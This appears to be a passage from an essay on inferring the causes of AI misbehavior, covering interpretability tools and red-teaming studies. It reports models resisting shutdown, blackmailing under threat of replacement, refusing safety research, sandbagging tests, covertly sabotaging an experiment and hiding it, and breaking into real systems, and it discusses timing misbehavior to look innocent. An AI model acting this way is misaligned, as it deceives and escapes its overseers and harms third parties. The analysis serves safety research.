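Even when researchers can test a circuit thoroughly, another circuit may pass the same tests. Suppose a network must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. One circuit could check whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then answer yes if only the first condition holds. Another could answer yes if only the first input is on or only the second is. Both circuits are right for every possible input. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* makes the same point with Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list into the same order by different steps.

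Interventions can sometimes distinguish between such competing explanations. If researchers disable the part of the first circuit that checks whether both inputs are on, that circuit will wrongly output yes when they are. The second circuit has no such part to disable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether criteria of this kind always leave a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

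"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" found no unique explanation in any of its cases. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether their steps matched the network's causes and effects, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. This problem, called non-identifiability, differs from the bad lot objection, which is that the true explanation may be missing from the candidates considered. Here the list of candidates was complete, and the tests still could not single one out.

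*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests were better than observation or intervention alone at identifying which units belonged to a circuit. But for a given set of units, every variant of the connections between them received the same score.

The difference between rival circuits matters to an overseer only if they would behave differently in some untested situation. If two explanations for the deleted monitor predict the same behavior toward every monitor the agent will ever encounter, an overseer can use either to choose a fix. But nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large language model, so overseers will seldom know whether the remaining explanations agree.

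In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed choosing between explanations of networks by comparing their explanatory virtues. The virtues come from four traditions in the philosophy of science, associated with Bayesian probability, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and explanation by general laws. The framework makes it harder to praise an explanation for accuracy alone when it is also vague or needlessly complicated. But they leave a clear definition of simplicity to future research, and simplicity is the virtue most likely to decide between two circuits that are otherwise equally good explanations.

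### Descriptions that confabulate

Natural language autoencoders avoid much of this labor by describing activations in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. The researchers trained the pair to make the recovered activation $\hat h$ as close as possible to the original $h$, and measured success by

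$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations and $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure does not require the text to be true, and the descriptions often contain confabulations, or invented details. For a prompt containing one line of a poem about a carrot, the descriptions referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. They therefore advise reading the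 descriptions for themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

These error rates cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text. Overseers care more about claims such as "the model is trying to mislead its grader", and nobody knows whether the verbalizer fabricates these more or less often.

Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description gives no support to the description's claims about what the activation does. Suppose a description reports that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

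An intervention can test whether the state a tool describes influences the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two made it give odd numbers more often. They conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but not that it is a belief, because a plain representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

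Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that unsupported details increased in their study of Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. They slowed the increase by having descriptions distinguish distributions of possible activations instead of pointing to a single activation.

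In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Applying the judge briefly at the end of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges.

Bazzani and Mossing also show that the descriptions can contain real information. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The tool was much worse at showing why the model gave an answer. In that test, a misleading mark pointed to the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the researchers removed the mark to see whether it had caused the model's error. Judgments about this based on the descriptions became no more accurate after the first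 fifth of training, and design changes that helped on most other tests did not help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

### Predicting the result of an edit

The most direct test of whether these tools explain ordinary behavior uses CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the Anthropic pipeline described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues published it in August 2026. All four had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they are unlikely to be biased against the tools.

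CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments on each unexpected behavior that the screening stage flags, and a judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

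The investigator also tested rival explanations. Gemma made the mistake about as often when it saw the function alone, so the surrounding code was not the cause. It still gave the wrong range in about 43% of responses when asked to look for bugs, which is evidence against the explanation that it had noticed the problem but left it out to be polite. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake in 57% of responses, which supports the explanation that names suggesting limits had misled it.

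Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims where the change fell in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

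A predictor agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three activation-reading tools up to five times. An activation oracle answered a question about a chosen part of the transcript. A natural language autoencoder described the activations at up to 32 tokens, and a sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens. The predictors could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

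The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each figure is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
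| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools still didn't help when the researchers varied the number of tool calls and tokens, studied a second model and a reasoning model, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings.

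### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one example, a user pasted in code that a decompiler had produced, and Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would give the same explanation if it saw the expression alone. Given only the transcript, it put the probability at 0.25. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization but never decompilers, which suggested a memorized association. The predictor raised its estimate to 0.72, and Gemma did repeat the explanation.

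In another example, a user asked about the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that nobody had mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder described Gemma as generating examples of famous streamers. That explanation is more appealing than the true one, and it led the predictor to misjudge a claim that the predictor had judged correctly from the transcript alone.

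Karvonen and colleagues trace the overall result to the fact that the tools' outputs rarely connected the behavior to the feature of the prompt that mattered, though they almost always described both. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly included the causal link in three, or 0.6%. Checking every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to just 1.2%.

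Weaker clues, in which at least one description supported the proposed link, appeared in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, such a clue alone would raise a claim's probability from 50% to about 61%. But that increase applies only if the predictor doesn't already have the same information, and here it mostly did. Adding the clues to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by 0.001.

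The tools also tended to make predictors more likely to conclude that an edit would have no effect, perhaps because the predictors saw no sign of a link. With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. An incident investigator who reasoned this way would tend to dismiss real causes.

### How far the result extends

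The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, including some with the AuditBench models, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and then test whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in one game, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of a model's hidden objective without access to its training data. Karvonen and colleagues think such implanted behavior is easier to find because it shows up in the activations as something foreign to the prompt. Natural behavior usually depends on something already in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

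They also give reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviors CHIVE found were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may internally represent what it is doing more clearly, though nobody has shown this. Investigators of real incidents can also concentrate on unusually specific tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test. Finally, the causal link may be in the activations, where better tools could find it, although it may instead be in the network's weights, which none of the three tools reads.

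Incident reports also often use interpretability tools to support claims about what a model believed. Detecting a representation of concealment can be valuable even if it doesn't show what caused the action. But a reading taken after the action may reflect the model registering what it has done rather than an earlier intention to do it. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now. This seems right, especially when investigators cannot rerun the incident, since they then have more reason to rely on the tools despite having fewer ways to check the results.

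Defenders of the tools often reply that their purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this too. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed researchers to a cause, described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and asked for five hypotheses. The cause was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts for every case and model. For example, both models could usually guess that faulty training data had led Claude to answer an English prompt in Russian. Four cases is a small sample, and the descriptions may not have been neutral because their writers already knew the answer. Still, the result suggests that someone investigating a single strange behavior should ask a language model for hypotheses before using an activation-reading tool. The tools may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for something nobody has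 noticed.

### Training models to predict the effect of edits

The CHIVE experiments also supplied the data for the training mentioned earlier, in which models learned to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 claims each, then tested them on a type of problem the training had not targeted. In each problem, a user described a personal dispute and gave an opinion about who was in the wrong, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion.

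Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that its verdict would change. Afterward, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model never said so before training, and afterward it did in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference. On new claims from CHIVE, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the transcript.

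To test whether Qwen3-8B was drawing on private knowledge of itself, the researchers trained a Llama model of similar size on the same claims about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior just as well. Another team found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, so the question remains open. For now, an overseer should treat a trained model's answer as a forecast, based on past experiments, that another model could have made.

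Such a model also needs someone to propose the edit. When the researchers instead trained the models to explain their behavior in their own words, the explanations helped weaker models predict the results of edits but made stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to name specific experiments with confidence, but they often mispredicted the results.

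## What can be inferred from a red-teaming result?

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for situations in which a model behaves badly. It can expose problems before anyone relies on the model, but it complicates abduction. The tester builds the situation that produces the anomaly, so the test itself is always a candidate explanation. Suppose the coding agent had deleted its monitor in a simulation, after a tester had tried forty versions of the task. The agent might have been trying to escape oversight or reduce latency, but the tester might also have found the one wording that made deleting the monitor look like part of the job.

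*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which people took as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded every session, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. He also noted that nobody had ruled out a more mundane explanation, that the apes signed almost at random until they got a treat. A prompt can cue a model in much the same way, so Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to use control conditions and to state the mundane explanations in advance.

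How much a missing control matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. A single clear transcript refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, even if the scenario is contrived, but it reveals little about how often the model would do so in ordinary use, or why. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behavior when they first ran their evaluations, so they had to modify the scenarios until some appeared. Their precautions against circular analysis make comparisons between factors more reliable, but the scenarios were still adjusted to produce misbehavior.

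### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, occasionally even when they were told to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the alternative explanation that the models could not tell whether finishing the math or allowing the shutdown took priority. They built a similar environment at Google DeepMind and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

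| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, which comes only after the math is finished | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted as a failure anything except an immediate request for the next problem, including an attempt to save work. Some failures in the second version were more serious, such as trying to rename the shutdown script.

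The last two versions best distinguish between the explanations. If Gemini valued its own survival, it should have resisted more when it faced replacement and still resisted once the math was done, but it did neither. The prioritized instruction also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in that version is probably below 0.3%, though it could resist again in a different environment.

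Palisade's own clarified prompts did not eliminate all of the resistance, and they worked less well in the Google DeepMind environment. Like the Google DeepMind team, Palisade's researchers attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task, and they had not claimed that the models had a survival drive.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the model might still recognize that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and not resist only because it gives more weight to explicit instructions. Nanda replied that a goal the model takes from its prompt is much easier to control than one it brings to every situation. The experiment is good evidence against a strong drive of the second kind. But it does little to allay the commenter's worry that a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, and that nobody can write an instruction for every harmful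 action that might serve a goal.

The design of the test also partly explains the failures. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in the first version, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the second version, the share rose to 89%. One of the researchers compared the setup to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

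### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In the main scenario of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model managing a fictional company's email learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced only replacement. No model blackmailed anyone when researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. Anthropic concluded that threats and goal conflicts caused the behavior, and suspected a combination of motives, including self-preservation and faulty reasoning about what was good for the company.

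The competing explanation is that the scenario pushed the models into blackmail. Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make harmful behavior more likely, and it removed the alternatives. For example, employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the board could not be reached. The prompt also included a sentence telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which removing that sentence cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

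An apparently harmless sentence had a very large effect, but this does not make the threat irrelevant. Anthropic prompted the models to deliberate about their next steps in every condition, including the one where no model blackmailed anyone. The most likely explanation is that the sentence and the threat worked together, since the sentence instructed the model to look for obstacles to its goals and the threat was such an obstacle. A blackmail rate of 18% is also far too high.

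Ambiguity explains less here than in the shutdown case. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 37% of runs when Anthropic added an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, which would be hard to misread. The model might still have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation in other scenarios, where models were about as likely to take an unsanctioned action whether or not it would achieve anything. They suggest that models may respond more to whatever stands out in a scenario than to the consequences of acting, although the scenarios' cues about consequences were often subtle.

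Even the effect of a goal conflict is ambiguous. A conflict might increase misbehavior because the model pursues its own goal against the company, or because it draws the model's attention to an opportunity the model would otherwise have overlooked. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* leaves this question open for its own results.

Investigators also need to check that an edit changed the behavior and not just the score. *Prism* describes an automated investigation of the blackmail test in which small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail indirectly, for example by asking a trusted ally to do it. The test's scorer missed these cases because it counted only threats that the model emailed to the victim, so an edit that made the blackmail indirect would have appeared to make the model safer.

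### Refusals to help with safety research

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside a simulated AI company. None did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused certain tasks, citing concerns about the direction of the research, its scope, or their involvement in their own training. The refused work included research on making AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves, which a model trying to protect its successors might be expected to refuse.

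Anthropic's rival explanation is that the models took such requests for attempts to get around their safeguards. The evidence comes from similar cases with a later model, Opus 4.6, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed for the original cases. Further experiments could distinguish the two explanations. If suspicion caused the refusals, credible proof that the request was genuine should reduce them, and the models should refuse equally odd requests on unrelated subjects about as often. Neither should happen if the models object to the research itself.

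An open refusal is less worrying than sabotage under either explanation, because the researchers know that the work has not been done. The lack of sabotage is only modestly reassuring, though, because, as UK AISI points out, a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success.

### Why did o3 underperform?

The dispute over o3 is harder to resolve because both sides ran experiments to find the cause. It concerns the math test described earlier, in which the model would lose its deployment and its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored high. Like DeepSeek R1, o3 sometimes responded by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

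Schoen and colleagues studied this behavior in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They concluded that following instructions or satisfying an imagined grader did not fully explain it, and that o3 was at least partly trying to avoid losing its deployment or abilities. They did not claim that o3 wanted to preserve itself.

Aditya and Gerson reached the more benign conclusion that confusion about the user's intent fully explained the behavior of both R1 and o3. The two clarifying edits that had worked on R1 also stopped o3 from sandbagging. Elsewhere in their post, they said they were less confident about o3 because they could not read its full chain of thought to see whether it had misread the warning as R1 did.

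Schoen challenged this conclusion in the comments with three pieces of evidence. First, it took a great deal of explicit instruction to stop o3 from sandbagging. The reply was that both explanations predict this, because clearer instructions would gradually remove confusion or outweigh a wish to be deployed.

Second, o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. A model that took any documented consequence as a hint to score badly should have reacted to all of them. But the prompt opened with a statement that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. When a high score would prevent deployment, o3 might therefore have scored badly to give the testers what they seemed to want. It would have had no such reason when a high score only got the developers fired. The reply therefore proposed removing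 the reference to deployment from the prompt and varying the consequences again.

Schoen already had such data from a broader set of experiments with 200 samples. Under many prompts that did not mention deployment, o3 still sandbagged to a statistically significant degree when a high score would mean losing deployment or knowledge. Its sandbagging for the unrelated consequences was not statistically significant under any prompt. The other side accepted that this answered the objection.

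The third piece of evidence is weaker. When o3 graded its own transcripts, it decided that nobody would believe it had been confused. But a model reading a transcript afterward may judge the situation differently from the model that was taking the test. Schoen did not base the argument on this result.

The two sides still disagree about the edits that stopped the sandbagging. Schoen expects that researchers can nearly always find some prompt change that makes misbehavior disappear, and would not feel reassured if such a change stopped a model caught sandbagging in real use. Aditya and Gerson's side replied that they had not searched for edits that worked on o3, but had developed them for R1 and tried them on o3 once. Neither edit told the model to do its best. This is a good answer to the concern that they chose edits to get the result they wanted, but it doesn't show that the edits changed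 only o3's understanding of the user, since they may also have made the warning less prominent. The two teams' documentation also differed, so a result from one version may not hold in the other.

Part of the disagreement is about how much each side is claiming. Schoen claims only that avoiding the consequences explains some of o3's sandbagging. Aditya and Gerson's side withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained it, but doubted there was strong evidence that deployment-seeking was a main cause. The experiments that varied the consequences seem to support Schoen's narrower claim.

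Both sets of results would make sense if o3 sandbagged only when a high score had a consequence it tended to avoid and the instructions left room to think that scoring badly was acceptable. Removing either condition would then stop the sandbagging. Schoen points to research on motivated reasoning, in which models reach the conclusion that the user wants what they are about to do. If o3 reasons this way, its confusion is real in a sense, but it arises selectively, when it supports what o3 already tends to do. Clearer prompts would then stop the sandbagging in the test without removing the underlying tendency, and the sandbagging could return wherever instructions left a gap.

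This still may not be a settled aim. An earlier version of o3, from before its safety training, sandbagged with no coherent pattern under the same variations. o3 may also assume that users want a model they can deploy, even when the prompt doesn't mention deployment. Researchers could test this by stating that the user has no interest in deploying the model, while keeping the consequences of a high score the same.

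### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort a red-teaming result in either direction. It may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the result too reassuring, or it may treat the test as a game without consequences, as some Gemini models did, which makes the result too alarming.

Anthropic looked for this effect by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model called the scenario real 107 times and an evaluation 324 times. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it called the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation. This suggests that tests could underestimate how often a model would misbehave in deployment. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and the model may have been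 more likely to call the scenario real in runs where its reasoning was already heading toward blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that the model's stated belief may not be its actual one.

The pattern is less clear in newer scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory where Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and the project lead overruled it. In the main transcript, Gemini secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the training run appeared to succeed without carrying out the experiment. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while eleven other models did so in 1 of 220 runs combined.

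Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned a possible evaluation more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Lynch and colleagues also acknowledge that the sabotage and the suspicion might both come from recognizing the scenario as a test.

Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't has another weakness, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In all six open-weight models studied, the best probe ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. The probes may partly detect differences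 in style, but the result shows that the relevant information can be present even when the model writes nothing about it. A model might mention obvious tests less often, because it only needs to reason about whether it is being tested when the answer is uncertain. This weakens the earlier finding that Kimi K2.5 behaved the same in the fundraising task whether or not it mentioned a test, since it may have recognized the test in both groups of runs.

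The inference also depends on what the model recognizes about the test. Aditya and Gerson distinguish noticing that a setting is artificial from working out what the test measures. A model that has only noticed the artificial setting has no clear strategy for gaming the result.

Counterfactual edits can still have this problem, because an edit may change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested as well as the factor it targets. Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic changes to a scenario, such as adding a goal conflict, could as much as double the odds that a Claude 4.5 model mentioned being tested. If an edit changes the rate of misbehavior, part of the change may therefore come from suspicion. Suspicion can also confound a simulated replication of a real incident.

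Realistic environments make tests harder for models to recognize, but only up to a point. UK AISI built a simulated coding environment and ran ordinary tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code in it. Models could not reliably tell these runs from real ones, but they could still identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves. This will be difficult to fix, because testing whether a model resists temptation requires a temptation that ordinary work seldom contains.

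### Does a run of benign explanations justify skepticism?

The list of ten benign explanations in *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* seems to support starting each new case with a low probability of misalignment. How much it supports this depends on how well the investigations would have recognized a misaligned model. Suppose that investigators reach a benign verdict in 95% of cases that really are benign, but also in 60% of cases that are not. If no alarming cases involved misalignment, the chance of ten benign verdicts in a row would be about 60% ($0.95^{10}$). If 20% of cases did, each investigation would reach a benign verdict with probability

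$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.6=0.88$$

and the chance of ten in a row would still be about 28%. The run of verdicts would favor the first possibility by only about two to one. With investigators who never made a mistake, it would favor it by more than nine to one.

The o3 dispute suggests that wrongly judging a model's behavior benign is a real risk. Two reasonable edits made the behavior look like confusion, and evidence against that explanation emerged only because another team had already run many more experiments on the same model. Few incidents will have a second team with that much data.

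These calculations also assume that the ten cases were chosen without regard to their outcomes, but the post collected only benign ones. Even a complete record would be selective, because researchers mostly investigate cases that are alarming and easy to reproduce. Dramatic behavior in an artificial scenario may be especially likely to have a benign explanation, while investigators may never see a quiet, damaging change to real code.

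Some findings are less benign, such as the laziness that *Model Incrimination* documents in Kimi K2 Thinking. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether to cancel the job openly, noted that this would alert the team, and decided to "intervene subtly". When the project lead later questioned it, Gemini admitted hiding its actions. It may have thought it was in a simulation, but misunderstanding the project lead's wishes is a poor explanation for that run.

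It is still reasonable to be skeptical at first of an isolated strange action, because models make many mistakes and Järviniemi and colleagues had to work to elicit any unsanctioned behavior. The case for skepticism is weaker when the evidence includes concealment, which ordinary mistakes rarely produce.

### Innocent explanations as cover

A capable misaligned model would have reason to act when an innocent explanation was available. In one of the early blackmail demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 3.6 drafted a message that hinted at the executive's affair without making an explicit threat. According to Anthropic's description of the transcript, the model reasoned that this wording preserved plausible deniability. An agent that wanted to remove its monitor could similarly wait until the monitor was slow.

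This changes what an innocent appearance is worth as evidence. Suppose 5% of monitor deletions are misaligned, and 90% of the others happen where there is a good innocent explanation. If misaligned agents are careless and only 30% of their deletions have such an explanation, then finding one reduces the probability of misalignment to

$$\frac{0.05\times0.30}{0.05\times0.30+0.95\times0.90}\approx1.7\%$$

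If misaligned agents time their deletions so that 95% of them have an innocent explanation, the probability of misalignment stays at about 5%. The latency explanation would be just as simple and convincing as before, but it would no longer be evidence of innocence. Inference to the best explanation is vulnerable here because the model being investigated can influence which explanation looks best.

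Investigators can look for evidence that would be harder for a model to arrange. Honest mistakes should sometimes work against the model's suspected aim, so if its errors repeatedly weaken oversight and never strengthen it, the pattern is suspicious even when each error has a good excuse. Investigators can also vary circumstances that the model had no reason to prepare for, although a sufficiently cautious model might behave well throughout.

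### An auditing game with a known answer

Natural cases cannot show how often investigators find the true explanation, because nobody knows what it is. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers therefore planted a cause and asked others to find it. The first group taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, make 52 errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these invented errors. It also began exploiting the other five, which indicated a general objective of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit this objective.

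Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic gave them one of the 52 behaviors and asked them to identify its root cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams answered correctly, and the fourth, which could not see the training data, failed.

The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its personality, and started its replies with text that suggested a hidden scratchpad. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding mentioning reward models. Teams also used sparse autoencoders. One researcher had the fastest success, in 90 minutes, by searching for features that became active when a prompt described an AI with potentially concerning behaviors.

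Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that prompt worked just as well as the autoencoder. The autoencoder was more useful when starting from an odd recipe. Searching for similar text then found only more recipes, but the autoencoder's active features included some about reward models' errors. Turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

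The decisive step for the successful teams was finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. Hardly anyone who saw chocolate in a sushi recipe would think of reward models, so the data solved the problem of a bad lot by supplying the missing hypothesis. Only one team worked without the data, so we can't separate the value of the data from differences between the teams. Anthropic also warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

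The teams knew from the start that something was wrong with the model, unlike someone investigating a deletion that may have been an honest mistake. Nobody gave them an ordinary model to examine, so the game measured whether they could find a hidden objective, but not how often they would report one in a model that had none. In later audits, AI agents do the investigating, but these audits also need an ordinary model as a control.

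## How do incident reviews reach and revise their explanations?

After a real incident, nobody can tell investigators whether they found the right cause, as the organizers of an auditing game can. The developer also often has to explain publicly what happened before anyone has studied it closely. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reversed part of its explanation of why Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, and outside investigators changed the motive attributed to OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face.

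### Anthropic's first explanation

The Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, cybersecurity tests in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its assigned target went offline.

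Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on July 30, a week after the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. According to this explanation, the models had good reason to think they were offline, so they mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise.

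Much of the evidence fit the explanation. The models regularly called the internet simulated in their chains of thought, they pursued only the assigned data, and the research model stopped when it recognized that its target was real. But Anthropic also reported evidence that fit poorly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognized that the target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway.

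On September 9, Anthropic replaced this explanation with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It calls both tendencies misalignment, a broader use of the word than the definition given earlier, because neither requires the model to have known that its action was unwelcome.

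The UK AI Security Institute had been more guarded about an incident in its own tests. It reported that Mythos 5 had targeted people who had nothing to do with the exercise, but according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was not yet sure in August when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test.

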